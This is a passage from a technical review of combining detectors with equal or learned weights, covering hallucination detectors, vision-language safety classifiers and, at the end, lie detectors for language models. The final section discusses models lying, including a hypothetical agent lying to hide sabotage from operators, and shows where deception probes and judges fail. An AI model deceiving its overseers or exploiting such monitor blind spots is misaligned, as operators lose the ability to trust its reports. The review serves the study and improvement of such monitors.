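On the other maths dataset, OpenR1-Math, the weighted average scored 0.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while P(True) alone scored 0.86. This is odd because the allowed weights include 1 for P(True) and 0 for every other detector, which would match P(True) alone. With 700 labelled answers, estimation error should not account for a gap of 0.06.

The likely cause is the search, which tried 1,000 sets of weights for 19 detectors. If the software draws 19 weights at random between 0 and 1 and rescales them to sum to 1, the largest is rarely above 15% of the total. A search that starts from such draws must change the weights a lot to give one detector nearly all the weight. The method's performance on this dataset also levelled off as the number of labels grew, which fits a poor search better than a shortage of labels. A developer can guard against this by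 having the search also try each detector alone and the plain average.

The random forest reached 0.90 on the same answers, 0.04 above P(True). Unlike a weighted sum, it can use a detector's score in some cases and not in others. The single decision tree of Bakman and colleagues had performed far worse than the best detector, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that averaging many trees removes much of the randomness that makes a single tree unreliable.

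### How many labels each method needed

For each split, the researchers also trained the ensembles on smaller samples, from 10% to 70% of the dataset. Gains over the best single detector began at about 100 labelled answers. The weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 answers. Logistic regression stopped after 200 to 300 in most settings, but kept improving up to 400 or 500 on some datasets. Random forests and gradient boosting needed 300 to 500.

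We would expect this order from estimation error, since more flexible methods need more labels. But 100 labels for 19 weights is again far below Dawes's rule of thumb. The penalty in the logistic regression probably helps by keeping the coefficients small unless the labels clearly support larger ones.

Gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more training data. On claims about rivers, its AUROC fell from 0.675 to 0.669 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.674 to 0.663 for GPT-4o-mini as the share of data used for training rose from 20% to 70%. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The drops are small, but none of the other three methods had a comparable drop on these claims.

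The amount of information in 100 labels can vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly on HotpotQA, one of the two factual datasets, so 100 labelled answers include about seven wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini answered only 8% correctly on SimpleQA, so 100 labelled answers include about eight correct ones. Long answers are counted by paragraph, and 100 labelled paragraphs contain about 3,200 labelled claims.

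Choosing the best single detector also requires labels. Chauhan and colleagues argue that a developer with enough labelled answers to identify it can use the same labels to fit an ensemble with almost no extra effort. This is a good argument against choosing a single detector, but not against weighting all detectors equally, which requires only a few labels to check that no detector tends to rate correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than actual hallucinations.

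### From one dataset to another in the same domain

A developer often has labels for one kind of question but must use the ensemble on another. The researchers tested this with pairs of datasets, such as two sets of maths problems, by training on one and testing on the other. They tested both directions for every pair except programming, where they tested only one, which gives seven transfers per model and 28 in total.

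The transferred ensemble beat the best single detector in 23 cases, tied in two and lost in three, by 0.01 or 0.02. Compared with an ensemble trained on the target dataset, it lost at most 0.03, and in 13 cases it lost nothing. Each comparison again used the best of the four methods and the best single detector for that case, both chosen in hindsight.

The changes in these tests are mild. Chauhan and colleagues kept the model and the domain the same, so they did not test a move from maths to factual questions or from one model's answers to another's. The tests also measure only ranking. Bakman and colleagues found that a detector can rank answers well on both trivia and maths and still need very different thresholds for the two. The same could happen here. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 11% of HotpotQA questions and 92% of SimpleQA questions, so probabilities fitted on one dataset would be far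 off on the other even if the ranking stayed accurate.

Within a single dataset, the ensembles did give good probabilities, as measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability of being correct assigned to answers and the share of those answers that are correct. The best ensemble had the lowest error in 29 of 32 settings, and its error was never above 0.06. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, logistic regression had an error of 0.08 and the weighted average 0.42. Both had an AUROC of 0.83, so they ranked the answers about equally well, but only logistic regression converts the result to a probability. A plain average can also be converted by fitting a logistic regression with the average as its only input, so this benefit doesn't require learning a weight for each detector.

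### The missing comparison with equal weights

Neither study includes a plain average. The second study's appendix has a row called "Ensemble (avg)", but this is the weighted average with tuned weights. The results support combining detectors over selecting one, but they provide much less evidence on whether learned weights are better than a plain average.

A detector called CoCoA is the closest thing to an untrained combination. It multiplies an answer's average word probability by its similarity to other answers to the same question. The best learned ensemble beat CoCoA by 0.03 to 0.06 in the three settings where CoCoA was the best single detector. But CoCoA uses only two of the 19 signals, and a plain average of all 19 might have done better or worse.

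The results for single detectors suggest where averaging would work. On SimpleQA with GPT-4o, the median detector's AUROC was only 0.02 below the best, so a plain average would probably have done well. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median was 0.18 below P(True). That converts to a gap of 0.36 in prediction rejection ratio, slightly larger than the 0.33 gap at which averaging failed badly in the experiments of Bakman and colleagues. Learned weights or selection would be better there.

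### Fewer detectors, better results on HotpotQA

Chauhan and colleagues also built ensembles for developers with limited access to the model. An ensemble of text-only detectors beat the best detector of its kind in 19 of 20 settings with short answers. An ensemble of six detectors based on the word probabilities of a single answer beat the best detector of its kind in only 11 of 20. Those six detectors summarize the same probabilities and overlap heavily, so combining them adds little.

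They call the text-only ensembles nearly as effective as the full ones, which is true by number of wins, but the full ensembles' AUROC was 0.03 higher on average. The text-only ensembles beat the best single detector of any kind in 10 of the 20 settings, so access to a strong detector such as P(True) often mattered as much as combining detectors.

The text-only ensemble did better than the full one only on HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 0.857 against 0.822. Adding useful information should reduce accuracy only if the error from fitting the extra weights outweighs the benefit of the information. That is plausible here because only about 49 of the 700 training answers are wrong.

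But the two figures may not come from the same runs. The best text-only detector has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best detector overall has 0.818, even though the overall set includes every text-only detector. Two other settings have similar but smaller discrepancies. A mismatch of 0.010 explains less than a third of the 0.035 gap between the ensembles.

The stated uncertainty of about 0.01 to 0.02 is also too small for new questions, because it reflects how much the result varies between 25 splits of the same 1,000 questions. With 70 wrong answers in the dataset, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for an AUROC of 0.82. Differences between ensembles on the same answers are more precise than that, but the full ensemble's gain of 0.004 over the best detector on this dataset is still weak evidence that the ensemble is better.

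### When most detectors are near chance

All four models in the second study are closed, so the ensembles could not include probes. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, many based on internal activations, on up to 12 open models and found much larger differences in quality between methods. On HaluBench, a set of freely generated answers, two trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while methods that need no labels stayed near chance.

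Equal weights would be a poor choice for such a set. If the scores are normally distributed and have independent noise, averaging a detector that has an AUROC of 0.91 with three useless ones lowers the AUROC to 0.75. Learned weights or detector selection can avoid most of this loss.

On RAGTruth, another set of freely generated answers, all 22 methods had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. With only 100 test answers, none of these results is clearly better than chance, so there was hardly any signal to combine.

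Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main finding concerns their datasets, four of which (out of six) place both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. Weights learned on such a dataset could favour detectors that pick up differences in wording, and those detectors would be useless on freely written answers.

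### One weight for four languages

Two studies from 2026 do compare fixed with fitted weights, for detectors that mark the false parts of a text. One was an entry in a competition on texts about images, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, combined a small model, trained on the competition's data to score each token (a word or part of a word), with a judge about 100 times larger that had no such training. The combined score was

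score = α × small model + (1 − α) × judge

One of the competition's three main measures was the rank correlation between each character's score and the share of annotators who marked that character as false, for any type of error. The table shows this correlation averaged over the four languages on 1,533 validation texts.

| Weight α on the small model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
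|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.330 | 0.428 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.457 |

Equal weights did badly, at 0.330, because the judge marks whole phrases and its coarse scores then dominate the ranking of characters. The exact weight hardly mattered once it was at least 0.8.

Schwartz used a weight of 0.8 for every language and also tried a separate weight for each, tuned on that language's 362 to 401 validation texts. The single weight did better on the hidden test set. Schwartz doesn't report the margin and trained each configuration only once, so the difference may be small. Tuning could improve little because the curve was so flat, and dividing the labels among four languages made each weight less certain.

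The judge also looked less useful on the validation texts than on the test set. Its correlation was 0.287 on validation, no better than marking nothing, and 0.355 on the test set. (Marking nothing scores above zero because the measure counts a text as a perfect match when neither the annotators nor the detector mark anything.) Adding the judge to the small model raised the correlation by 0.003 on validation and by 0.031 on the test set.

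The best weights probably differed between languages. On the test set, the judge was better than the small model in English and worse by 0.12 to 0.14 in the other three languages. But on the English validation texts, the judge scored only 0.264 against the small model's 0.425, so tuning on them would have shifted weight toward the small model, which was the weaker of the two on the English test set.

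Schwartz attributes this to noisier validation labels. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, by the organisers Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), suggests another cause. About a third of the test set, 400 texts per language, was written by people who inserted errors on purpose, and the training data from which Schwartz took the validation set contained no such texts. The two explanations are compatible, since annotators agreed more on the human-written texts.

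### Four critics of unequal quality

The other study, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026), found a large advantage for learned weights. The researchers needed labels for every token to train a small detector of errors in maths solutions. They had four language models, which they call critics, mark the errors in each solution several times. A critic's score for a token is the share of its attempts that marked it.

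They combined the four scores either with equal weights or with weights that sum to 1 and minimise the squared error against reference labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. The table gives the F1 for false tokens as a percentage.

| | Equal weights | Learned weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four critics | 60.21 | 78.16 | 17.95 |
| Three critics | 66.75 | 78.76 | 12.01 |
| Two critics | 69.97 | 78.77 | 8.80 |

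The strongest critic, o4-mini, had an F1 of 71 by itself on one maths benchmark, while the other three had 44 to 55. Adding each weak critic made plain averaging perform worse. With learned weights, adding weak critics hardly changed the result, because they got almost no weight. About 0.60 of the weight went to o4-mini, 0.30 to GPT-4.1 and 0.09 to QwQ-32B, which leaves about 0.01 for the fourth critic.

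Part of the gain may come from the threshold, which Min and colleagues fixed at 0.5 for both methods. If every critic is consistent, each scores a token either 0 or 1. With four equal weights, a token that two critics mark then scores exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so at least three must agree to flag it. With the learned weights, o4-mini can flag a token alone, and the other three together cannot flag one without it. They affect the result only when o4-mini is inconsistent. For example, if o4-mini marks a token in half its attempts and GPT-4.1 marks it every time, the score is 0.60, which is above the threshold.

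A lower threshold would have helped the plain average, because both methods left almost every token in correct solutions unmarked and so had room to mark more. Min and colleagues did not report the F1 of the combined labels at other thresholds, but a further experiment suggests that the threshold does not fully explain the learned weights' advantage. They trained detectors on each set of labels and compared them at about the same false alarm rate, 4% of the tokens in correct solutions. Detectors trained on labels from the learned weights beat both those trained on labels from the plain average and those trained on o4-mini's labels alone. In this case, learning the weights therefore worked better than averaging or selection.

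The reference labels may favour o4-mini somewhat, because OpenAI made both o4-mini and the two models that produced the labels. The weights would then partly reflect o4-mini's similarity to those models as well as accuracy. People rated a sample of the reference labels 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science, which limits how large this effect could be.

Min and colleagues learned the weights on a small held-out set whose size they do not report. Estimation error was still low. Weights learned on two separate datasets differed by less than 2%. When the researchers resampled the solutions 1,000 times, the 95% interval for o4-mini's weight was 0.52 to 0.65 on one dataset and 0.53 to 0.64 on the other. Combining four critics requires only three free weights, and each solution provides labels for hundreds of tokens, although tokens from the same solution are not independent.

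The different fixed weights help explain why the two token-level results differ. Min and colleagues compared learned weights with equal ones, which were far from the optimum. Schwartz's fixed weight of 0.8 already favoured the better detector, so learning a weight for each language could add almost nothing. On Schwartz's validation texts, equal weights were also much worse than unequal ones, by 0.13. Both studies had a dominant detector, and most of the benefit came from knowing roughly which one it was. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed Schwartz's weight for English, because the validation texts did not show how good the judge would be in English.

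## Scene-safety judgements: choosing models and weights on development benchmarks

The hallucination studies mostly tested their weights on the same kind of questions they had used to fit them. Developers may have plenty of labels, but for cases that differ from those their detectors will meet. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested fourteen open models that judge whether a pictured situation is safe. They chose models and weights on 1,471 labelled cases from two development benchmarks, then tested those choices on 2,859 cases from three others. Their main subject is what such benchmarks measure, and they used ensembles only as a baseline, so they tried fewer ways of combining scores than the hallucination studies did.

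### Judging a request against a picture

Suppose a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The request is harmless if the user is looking down on a rail yard, and dangerous if the user is standing on the track. Each model receives the picture, the request and an instruction to answer SAFE or UNSAFE. Its score is

score = log(p(UNSAFE) / p(SAFE))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive score means that the model's answer is UNSAFE. Each model is therefore one detector.

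The fourteen models have 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters, so they fit on a single graphics card. Larger models may behave differently. On the MSSBench chat benchmark, the best of the fourteen labelled 74.9% of cases correctly, compared with 88.4% for the commercial model Claude Opus 5.5.

The last column of the table gives the median AUROC of the fourteen models when they see only the request and not the picture.

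| Benchmark | Cases | Use | What differs between safe and unsafe cases | AUROC from the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench embodied (simulator scenes) | 760 | Development | Picture, and usually the request | 0.645 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO, merged | 711 | Development | Picture and request | 0.706 |
| MSSBench chat | 1,200 | Test | Picture only | 0.500 |
| VSCBench | 1,500 | Test | Picture only | 0.500 |
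| ASIMOV | 159 | Test | Request only | 0.650 |
| HoliSafe | 1,400 | Reported separately | Mostly the request | 0.831 |

A model can do fairly well on both development benchmarks by reading the request and ignoring the picture. This shortcut doesn't help on MSSBench chat and VSCBench, where the safe and unsafe cases come with the same requests. Such shortcuts are common in this field. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) audited five public benchmarks of this type and found that in each, the picture alone or the text alone could predict the labels.

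### A standardised average of two models

Barrios and Barrios combined two models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B. They first put each model's scores on a common scale:

z = (score − median) / interquartile range

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. It and the median do the same job as the standard deviation and the mean, but a few extreme scores hardly affect them. The combined score is a weighted average of the two z's, and each model's weight is

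w = max(0, 1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the model's scores with the picture and its scores without it. If a model ranks the cases almost the same way without the picture, its scores depend mostly on the request, so it gets a low weight. Computing these weights requires no labels.

The table compares the two models with their equal-weight average. Benchmarks are ordered by how much the average improved on the better model.

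| | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B | Equal weights | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.898 | +0.038 |
| MSSBench embodied | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.692 | +0.025 |
| HoliSafe | 0.864 | 0.823 | 0.875 | +0.011 |
| VSCBench | 0.832 | 0.773 | 0.837 | +0.006 |
| ASIMOV | 0.682 | 0.769 | 0.770 | +0.002 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO | 0.605 | 0.691 | 0.661 | −0.030 |

Averaging helped most where the two models were equally good and stopped helping once one model led the other by about 0.09. Across the development and test benchmarks, only the gain on MSSBench chat is clearly larger than chance would produce.

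The unsafe pictures in MSSBench chat tend to be larger files, which could have produced this gain. A rule that labels any picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe is right 82.3% of the time. But when Barrios and Barrios padded every picture to the same size, the weighted average still had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.853 for the better model.

The medians and ranges come from the batch of cases being scored, so a developer needs a batch of unlabelled cases similar to those found in real use. Barrios and Barrios also tried taking the medians and ranges from the development benchmarks, along with the weights and the threshold. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on safe and on unsafe cases, then fell from 83.0% to 74.1% on MSSBench chat, but by less than two points on VSCBench and ASIMOV.

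The threshold is the average score of the batch, so the method labels about half of any batch unsafe. In batches made up entirely of unsafe MSSBench chat cases, it caught only 52.5% of them.

### No weighting clearly beat equal weights

The best of three alternative weightings only tied with equal weights on the development benchmarks. For the chosen pair, mean AUROC was 0.677 with equal weights, 0.678 with weights based on ρ, and 0.664 when each model was weighted by how much the picture changed its score. With all fourteen models in the ensemble, this last weighting gave 0.646, against 0.686 for equal weights.

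On each of the six benchmarks, the weights based on ρ changed the pair's AUROC by at most 0.004 in either direction. They raised the mean balanced accuracy on the test benchmarks from 74.5% to 75.7%, but most of this gain came from ASIMOV, where the difference was about four cases.

Barrios and Barrios also used the development labels to choose one fixed pair of weights for all cases. The best weights on the development benchmarks were 0.2 for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.8 for LFM2.5-VL-3B. On the test benchmarks, these weights lowered the mean AUROC from 0.836 to 0.822, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.022 to −0.004.

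Too few labels can hardly explain this loss, since 1,471 labelled cases were used to choose a single weight. The development benchmarks were misleading about how the two models compared. On those benchmarks, LFM2.5-VL-3B had a mean AUROC of 0.68 and Qwen3.5-2B had 0.64, so a large weight on LFM2.5-VL-3B made sense. On the test benchmarks, the two were nearly equal, at 0.800 and 0.791, and Qwen3.5-2B was clearly better on VSCBench.

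Most of the gap on development came from how the second benchmark was put together. It has 300 safe cases, all from MOSSBench, and 411 unsafe ones, 244 from MOSSBench and 167 from SIUO. On the MOSSBench cases alone, the two models had similar AUROCs, 0.744 for LFM2.5-VL-3B and 0.723 for Qwen3.5-2B. Given these figures and the AUROCs on the merged benchmark, the AUROC for separating the unsafe SIUO cases from the safe MOSSBench ones works out to 0.61 for LFM2.5-VL-3B and 0.43, worse than chance, for Qwen3.5-2B.

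That comparison doesn't separate danger from any other difference between the two collections, such as how their requests are worded. Without the SIUO cases, the models' development means would have been 0.70 and 0.69, and the best weight would probably have been closer to one half.

Adding a third model to the pair failed in a similar way. Results on the development benchmarks favoured LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model from 2024, but adding it lowered the test mean from 0.836 to 0.824. LLaVA had the highest development mean of all fourteen models, 0.753, but its own test mean was only 0.666. It is good at judging requests, with an AUROC on HoliSafe of 0.913 without the picture and 0.890 with it. But on VSCBench, where only the picture matters, its AUROC was 0.553, barely above chance.

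Barrios and Barrios did not fit weights to labels from the test benchmarks, so their results don't show how well such weights would have worked. The hallucination studies suggest that they could have improved the results slightly.

### The choice of models was close to a coin toss

Barrios and Barrios chose the pair by a fixed rule. They averaged every possible pair of models and picked the one with the highest mean AUROC on the development benchmarks. Each model could have at most 4 billion parameters, to fit on a small graphics card.

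The winning pair had a development mean of 0.678, and LFM2.5-VL-3B with the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B had 0.677. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, each mean has a standard error of about 0.014, so the difference is too small to show which pair is better. When Barrios and Barrios resampled the development cases 1,000 times, the rule picked the winning pair in 40.9% of the draws and the pair with Qwen3.5-0.8B in 56.0%.

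The choice of pair mattered a lot on the test benchmarks. LFM2.5-VL-3B, the better member of both pairs, had a mean AUROC of 0.800 alone. The original pair scored 0.836, which is 0.036 higher, and the other pair scored 0.788, which is 0.012 lower.

Barrios and Barrios therefore repeated the whole procedure many times, redrawing the development and test cases and choosing a pair again each time. The chosen pair's average gain over its better member was +0.005 (95% interval −0.030 to +0.041). The original pair may well be better than either of its members, but a developer could not count on this rule to find it.

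A study can easily miss this uncertainty if it picks an ensemble once and then computes an interval for that ensemble only. The interval leaves out the chance that slightly different labels would have led to another choice. The hallucination studies mostly avoided this problem by combining all their detectors.

Raising the limit on the number of parameters did not reliably lead to a better choice. The table shows the pair that the rule picked under different limits.

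| Limit on parameters | Pair picked | Development mean | Test mean | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion per model | Qwen3.5-2B, LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.678 | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| 5 billion per model | LFM2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.682 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| 8 billion in total | Qwen3.5-0.8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.832 |
| 9.7 billion in total | Qwen3.5-2B, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.690 | 0.780 | 0.911 |
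| None | Qwen3.5-9B, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.948 |

The development mean rises with each row, but the test mean does not. The rule picked LLaVA whenever the limit allowed it. Without a limit, there are 91 possible pairs, and the one ranked first on development had a lower test mean than the original pair, which ranked 23rd on development. The best pair on the test benchmarks, LFM2.5-VL-3B with Qwen3.5-9B (0.853), ranked sixth on development.

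The development labels still helped avoid bad pairs. Over all 91 pairs, the rank correlation between the development and test means was 0.77. The pair ranked first on development was also the best of all 91 on HoliSafe, where most of the signal is in the request, as it is in much of the development data.

Selecting a single model would have been even riskier. LLaVA was the best model on development but came eleventh of fourteen on the test benchmarks, with a mean of 0.666. Pairing it with Qwen3.5-9B raised the test mean to 0.811, but Qwen3.5-9B alone, which was second on development, had 0.847.

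A plain average of four small models, with no labels used for weighting, did about as well as the best of them, LFM2.5-VL-3B (test means of 0.799 and 0.800), even though two of the four scored only 0.661 and 0.712.

Weng and Li (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found a similar contrast between familiar and new benchmarks. They asked each of seven models to judge safety using 15 wordings of the same instruction, which makes each model an ensemble of 15 detectors. They compared the average score over all wordings with the score from the single best wording, using development labels to convert both to probabilities.

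The single wording gave better probabilities than the average for all seven models on new cases from the development benchmark, but the average was better for six of the seven on a different benchmark. Weng and Li recommend the single wording when cases in deployment match the development data, and the average when they may not.

### When one model is much better than the other

Averaging over several models protects against a bad choice, but it can't make up for a large difference in quality between them. The table shows one pair, Qwen3.5-9B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, across all six benchmarks. The last column uses the weights based on ρ, which need no labels.

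| | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Equal weights | Weights based on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 0.848 | 0.553 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| MSSBench chat | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| ASIMOV | 0.875 | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| MSSBench embodied | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO | 0.719 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.775 |
| HoliSafe | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

On VSCBench, Qwen3.5-9B is a dominant detector, and averaging it with LLaVA lowered the AUROC by 0.106. Assuming normally distributed detector scores, LLaVA would have needed an AUROC of at least 0.66 for a plain average to beat Qwen3.5-9B alone, even if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. On HoliSafe, where the two are about equally good, the same average had an AUROC 0.058 higher than the better detector.

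Unequal weights did help on VSCBench, where the weights based on ρ raised the AUROC by 0.023 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.042). This recovered less than a quarter of the loss, and using Qwen3.5-9B alone would have been much better. The same method lowered the AUROC by 0.008 on MSSBench chat and by 0.019 on MOSSBench and SIUO, so it does not reliably fix dominance.

Barrios and Barrios also measured how the gain from pairing depends on the two models. They took the ten pairs that five small models can form and tested each on five benchmarks, which gives 50 results. A regression then related the gain over the better model to three properties of the pair:

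- The gain fell by 0.435 per unit of quality gap, the difference between the two models' AUROCs.
- It fell by 0.076 per unit of error correlation, which measures how strongly the models tend to be wrong on the same cases.
- It rose by 0.072 per unit of the weaker model's AUROC.

In practice, these quantities vary by much less than one unit. An AUROC gap of 0.10 goes with a gain that is 0.044 smaller, a reduction larger than the chosen pair's entire gain on MSSBench chat. A rise of 0.10 in error correlation reduces the gain by only 0.008. On MSSBench chat, the average error correlation was 0.39 for pairs built on the same language model and 0.27 for pairs built on different ones. By the regression, that difference changes the gain by about 0.009 in AUROC. The AUROC gap between two of the five models on that benchmark can be as large as 0.20, which reduces the gain by about 0.09.

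Part of the effect of the quality gap is arithmetic. If the average's AUROC were always a fixed amount above the midpoint of the two models' AUROCs, its gain over the better model would fall by exactly 0.5 per unit of gap, which is close to the estimated 0.435.

Barrios and Barrios call the coefficients descriptive and give no significance tests, because the 50 results are not independent. Each of the five models appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual model could affect 20 results. The coefficients also come from small models of widely varying quality. Among detectors of similar quality, error correlation could matter more than the quality gap, because the gap would be small.

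The results for all 91 pairs also suggest that model quality matters more than variety. Pairs built on different language models had a median test mean of 0.765, compared with 0.786 for pairs built on the same language model, because most of the varied pairs included a weak model.

### Weighting models by how much they agree

Developers without labels can try to infer each detector's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Barrios and Barrios tested the method that Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. The method assumes that detectors make independent errors, so any agreement beyond chance comes from the detectors being right. It gives more weight to detectors that agree more with the rest.

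The ensemble combined LFM2.5-VL-3B with three models built on Qwen3.5 language models (MiniCPM-V-4.6 and the two smallest Qwen3.5 models). LFM2.5-VL-3B was the most accurate of the four on MSSBench chat (by only 0.001), on ASIMOV, and on MOSSBench and SIUO, but in each case agreement weighting gave it the lowest weight.

This is likely because related models share mistakes, which the method counts as evidence of accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or have the same architecture.

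A simplified calculation shows how this lowers the weight of the unrelated model. On MSSBench chat, the average rank correlation between scores was 0.60 for models built on the same language model and 0.53 for models built on different ones. Suppose the three related models have the first correlation with each other and the second with LFM2.5-VL-3B. The method looks for weights whose products match the correlations. If a is the weight of each related model and b is the weight of LFM2.5-VL-3B, then

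a × a = 0.60 and a × b = 0.53

This gives a = 0.77 and b = 0.68. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.26 for each related model and 0.23 for LFM2.5-VL-3B. The calculation uses no information about which model is right, so LFM2.5-VL-3B would get the lowest weight however accurate it was, as long as it correlated less with the other models than they did with each other.

Parisi and colleagues showed that their method can resist a group of detectors that err together if the group is small enough. Here, three of the four members were related models.

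The mistake did little harm because the weights stayed close to equal. Agreement weighting had a mean AUROC of 0.800 on the test benchmarks, compared with 0.799 for the plain average. The same mistake could do more harm in an ensemble where the related models agree much more strongly and the unrelated one is much better.

Barrios and Barrios also tried a method designed for judges with correlated errors. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers, and tries to separate them from true quality. In its own experiments, with 11 to 20 judges, it combined scores more accurately than plain averaging. With the four small models, one version of CARE had a test mean of 0.759 without labels and 0.743 when tuned on labelled cases, both well below the plain average. Four models may be too few to estimate the hidden factors.

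Another version of *CARE*, which gives only SAFE or UNSAFE labels and no ranking, did better, with a mean balanced accuracy of 75.1% on the test benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for the plain average. Unlike the weights chosen on the development benchmarks, it was tuned on 15% of the labelled cases from each test benchmark and scored on the other 85%.

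## Deception detectors: labels that do not match the lies met in use

Barrios and Barrios chose weights on benchmarks whose results did not correctly predict how two models would compare elsewhere. The problem is harder for deception detectors. Models rarely deceive unless induced to, so researchers get most of their labelled lies by telling a model to lie, giving it a role that calls for lying, or putting it under pressure. The calibration set may therefore contain none of the lies that matter most, such as those an agent tells to hide sabotage from its operators.

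Labels for lies are also less reliable than labels for hallucinations. A false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, so researchers must first find out what it believes, usually by asking the same question under neutral conditions.

Instructed lies have another drawback, because the deceptive instruction itself leaves traces in a model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish deceptive instructions from honest ones even when the inserted responses made no relevant claim and so contained no lie. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC on a calibration set of instructed lies without detecting lying.

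### One training set, five kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the benchmark's standard probe with the paper's own version for Llama-3.3-70B. Both probes were trained on pairs of statements made under honest and deceptive instructions, but the benchmark's probe reads layer 20 of the model and the paper's reads layer 40. The table gives their AUROCs.

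| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| False denials of knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The layer-20 and layer-40 probes detect instructed lies equally well. On insider trading, the layer-40 probe scores honest responses as more deceptive than lies, and the layer-20 probe makes the same error on false denials of knowledge. Weights fitted on either of these last two kinds of lie would favour the layer that fails on the other.

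The AUROC of 0.94 for false denials partly reflects wording, because nearly all these lies contain "I do not know" and few of the honest answers do. Among replies with exactly the same words, the layer-40 probe's AUROC was 0.78. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught none of the 139 lies in this dataset.

A judge that reads the transcript was the strongest detector overall in Liars' Bench, but it could not detect the false denials either, because the transcript does not show whether the model knows the answer.

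Al Zami and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset at a time. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers between datasets were worse than chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

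Choosing a probe built for the expected type of lie is not a reliable fix. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built probes for particular types of deception. The matching probe was among the best three for its type in only 8 of 16 cases.

### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

Suppose a developer learns weights to combine a probe and a judge whose scores are normally distributed with independent noise. On instructed lies, which resemble the probe's training data, the average lie scores 2.0 standard deviations above the average honest answer on the probe and 1.0 on the judge. In use, the model lies unprompted about its own work. The judge can check these lies against a log, so its gap rises to 1.5, while the probe's falls to 0.2.

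With independent noise, the best weights are proportional to the separations, so for instructed lies they are 2 to 1 in favour of the probe. The table compares these weights with other choices.

| Weights on probe and judge | How chosen | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Selection on instructed lies | 0.921 | 0.556 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | Learned on instructed lies | 0.943 | 0.726 |
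| 0.50 and 0.50 | Equal | 0.933 | 0.802 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | Learned on an even mix | 0.915 | 0.832 |
| 0.12 and 0.88 | Learned on unprompted lies | 0.813 | 0.858 |

Compared with equal weights, the weights learned on instructed lies raise AUROC by 0.010 on instructed lies but lower it by 0.076 on unprompted ones. Collecting more instructed lies reduces estimation error, but it only brings the learned weights closer to 0.67 and 0.33, which give an AUROC of 0.726 on unprompted lies. A test on new instructed lies would not reveal the problem, because the learned weights outperform equal weights on those lies.

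Replacing half of the instructed lies with unprompted ones would shift the best weights to 0.40 and 0.60 without adding any labels. These weights beat the plain average on unprompted lies by 0.030.

Distribution shift can also happen to favour learned weights. If the lies met in use were false denials of knowledge, on which the judge had a separation of 0.2 and the probe 1.5, the weights learned on instructed lies would score 0.844 and equal weights 0.802. A developer who has never seen the lies met in use cannot know whether the shift will favour learned or equal weights.

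### Anthropic's study of trained lie detectors

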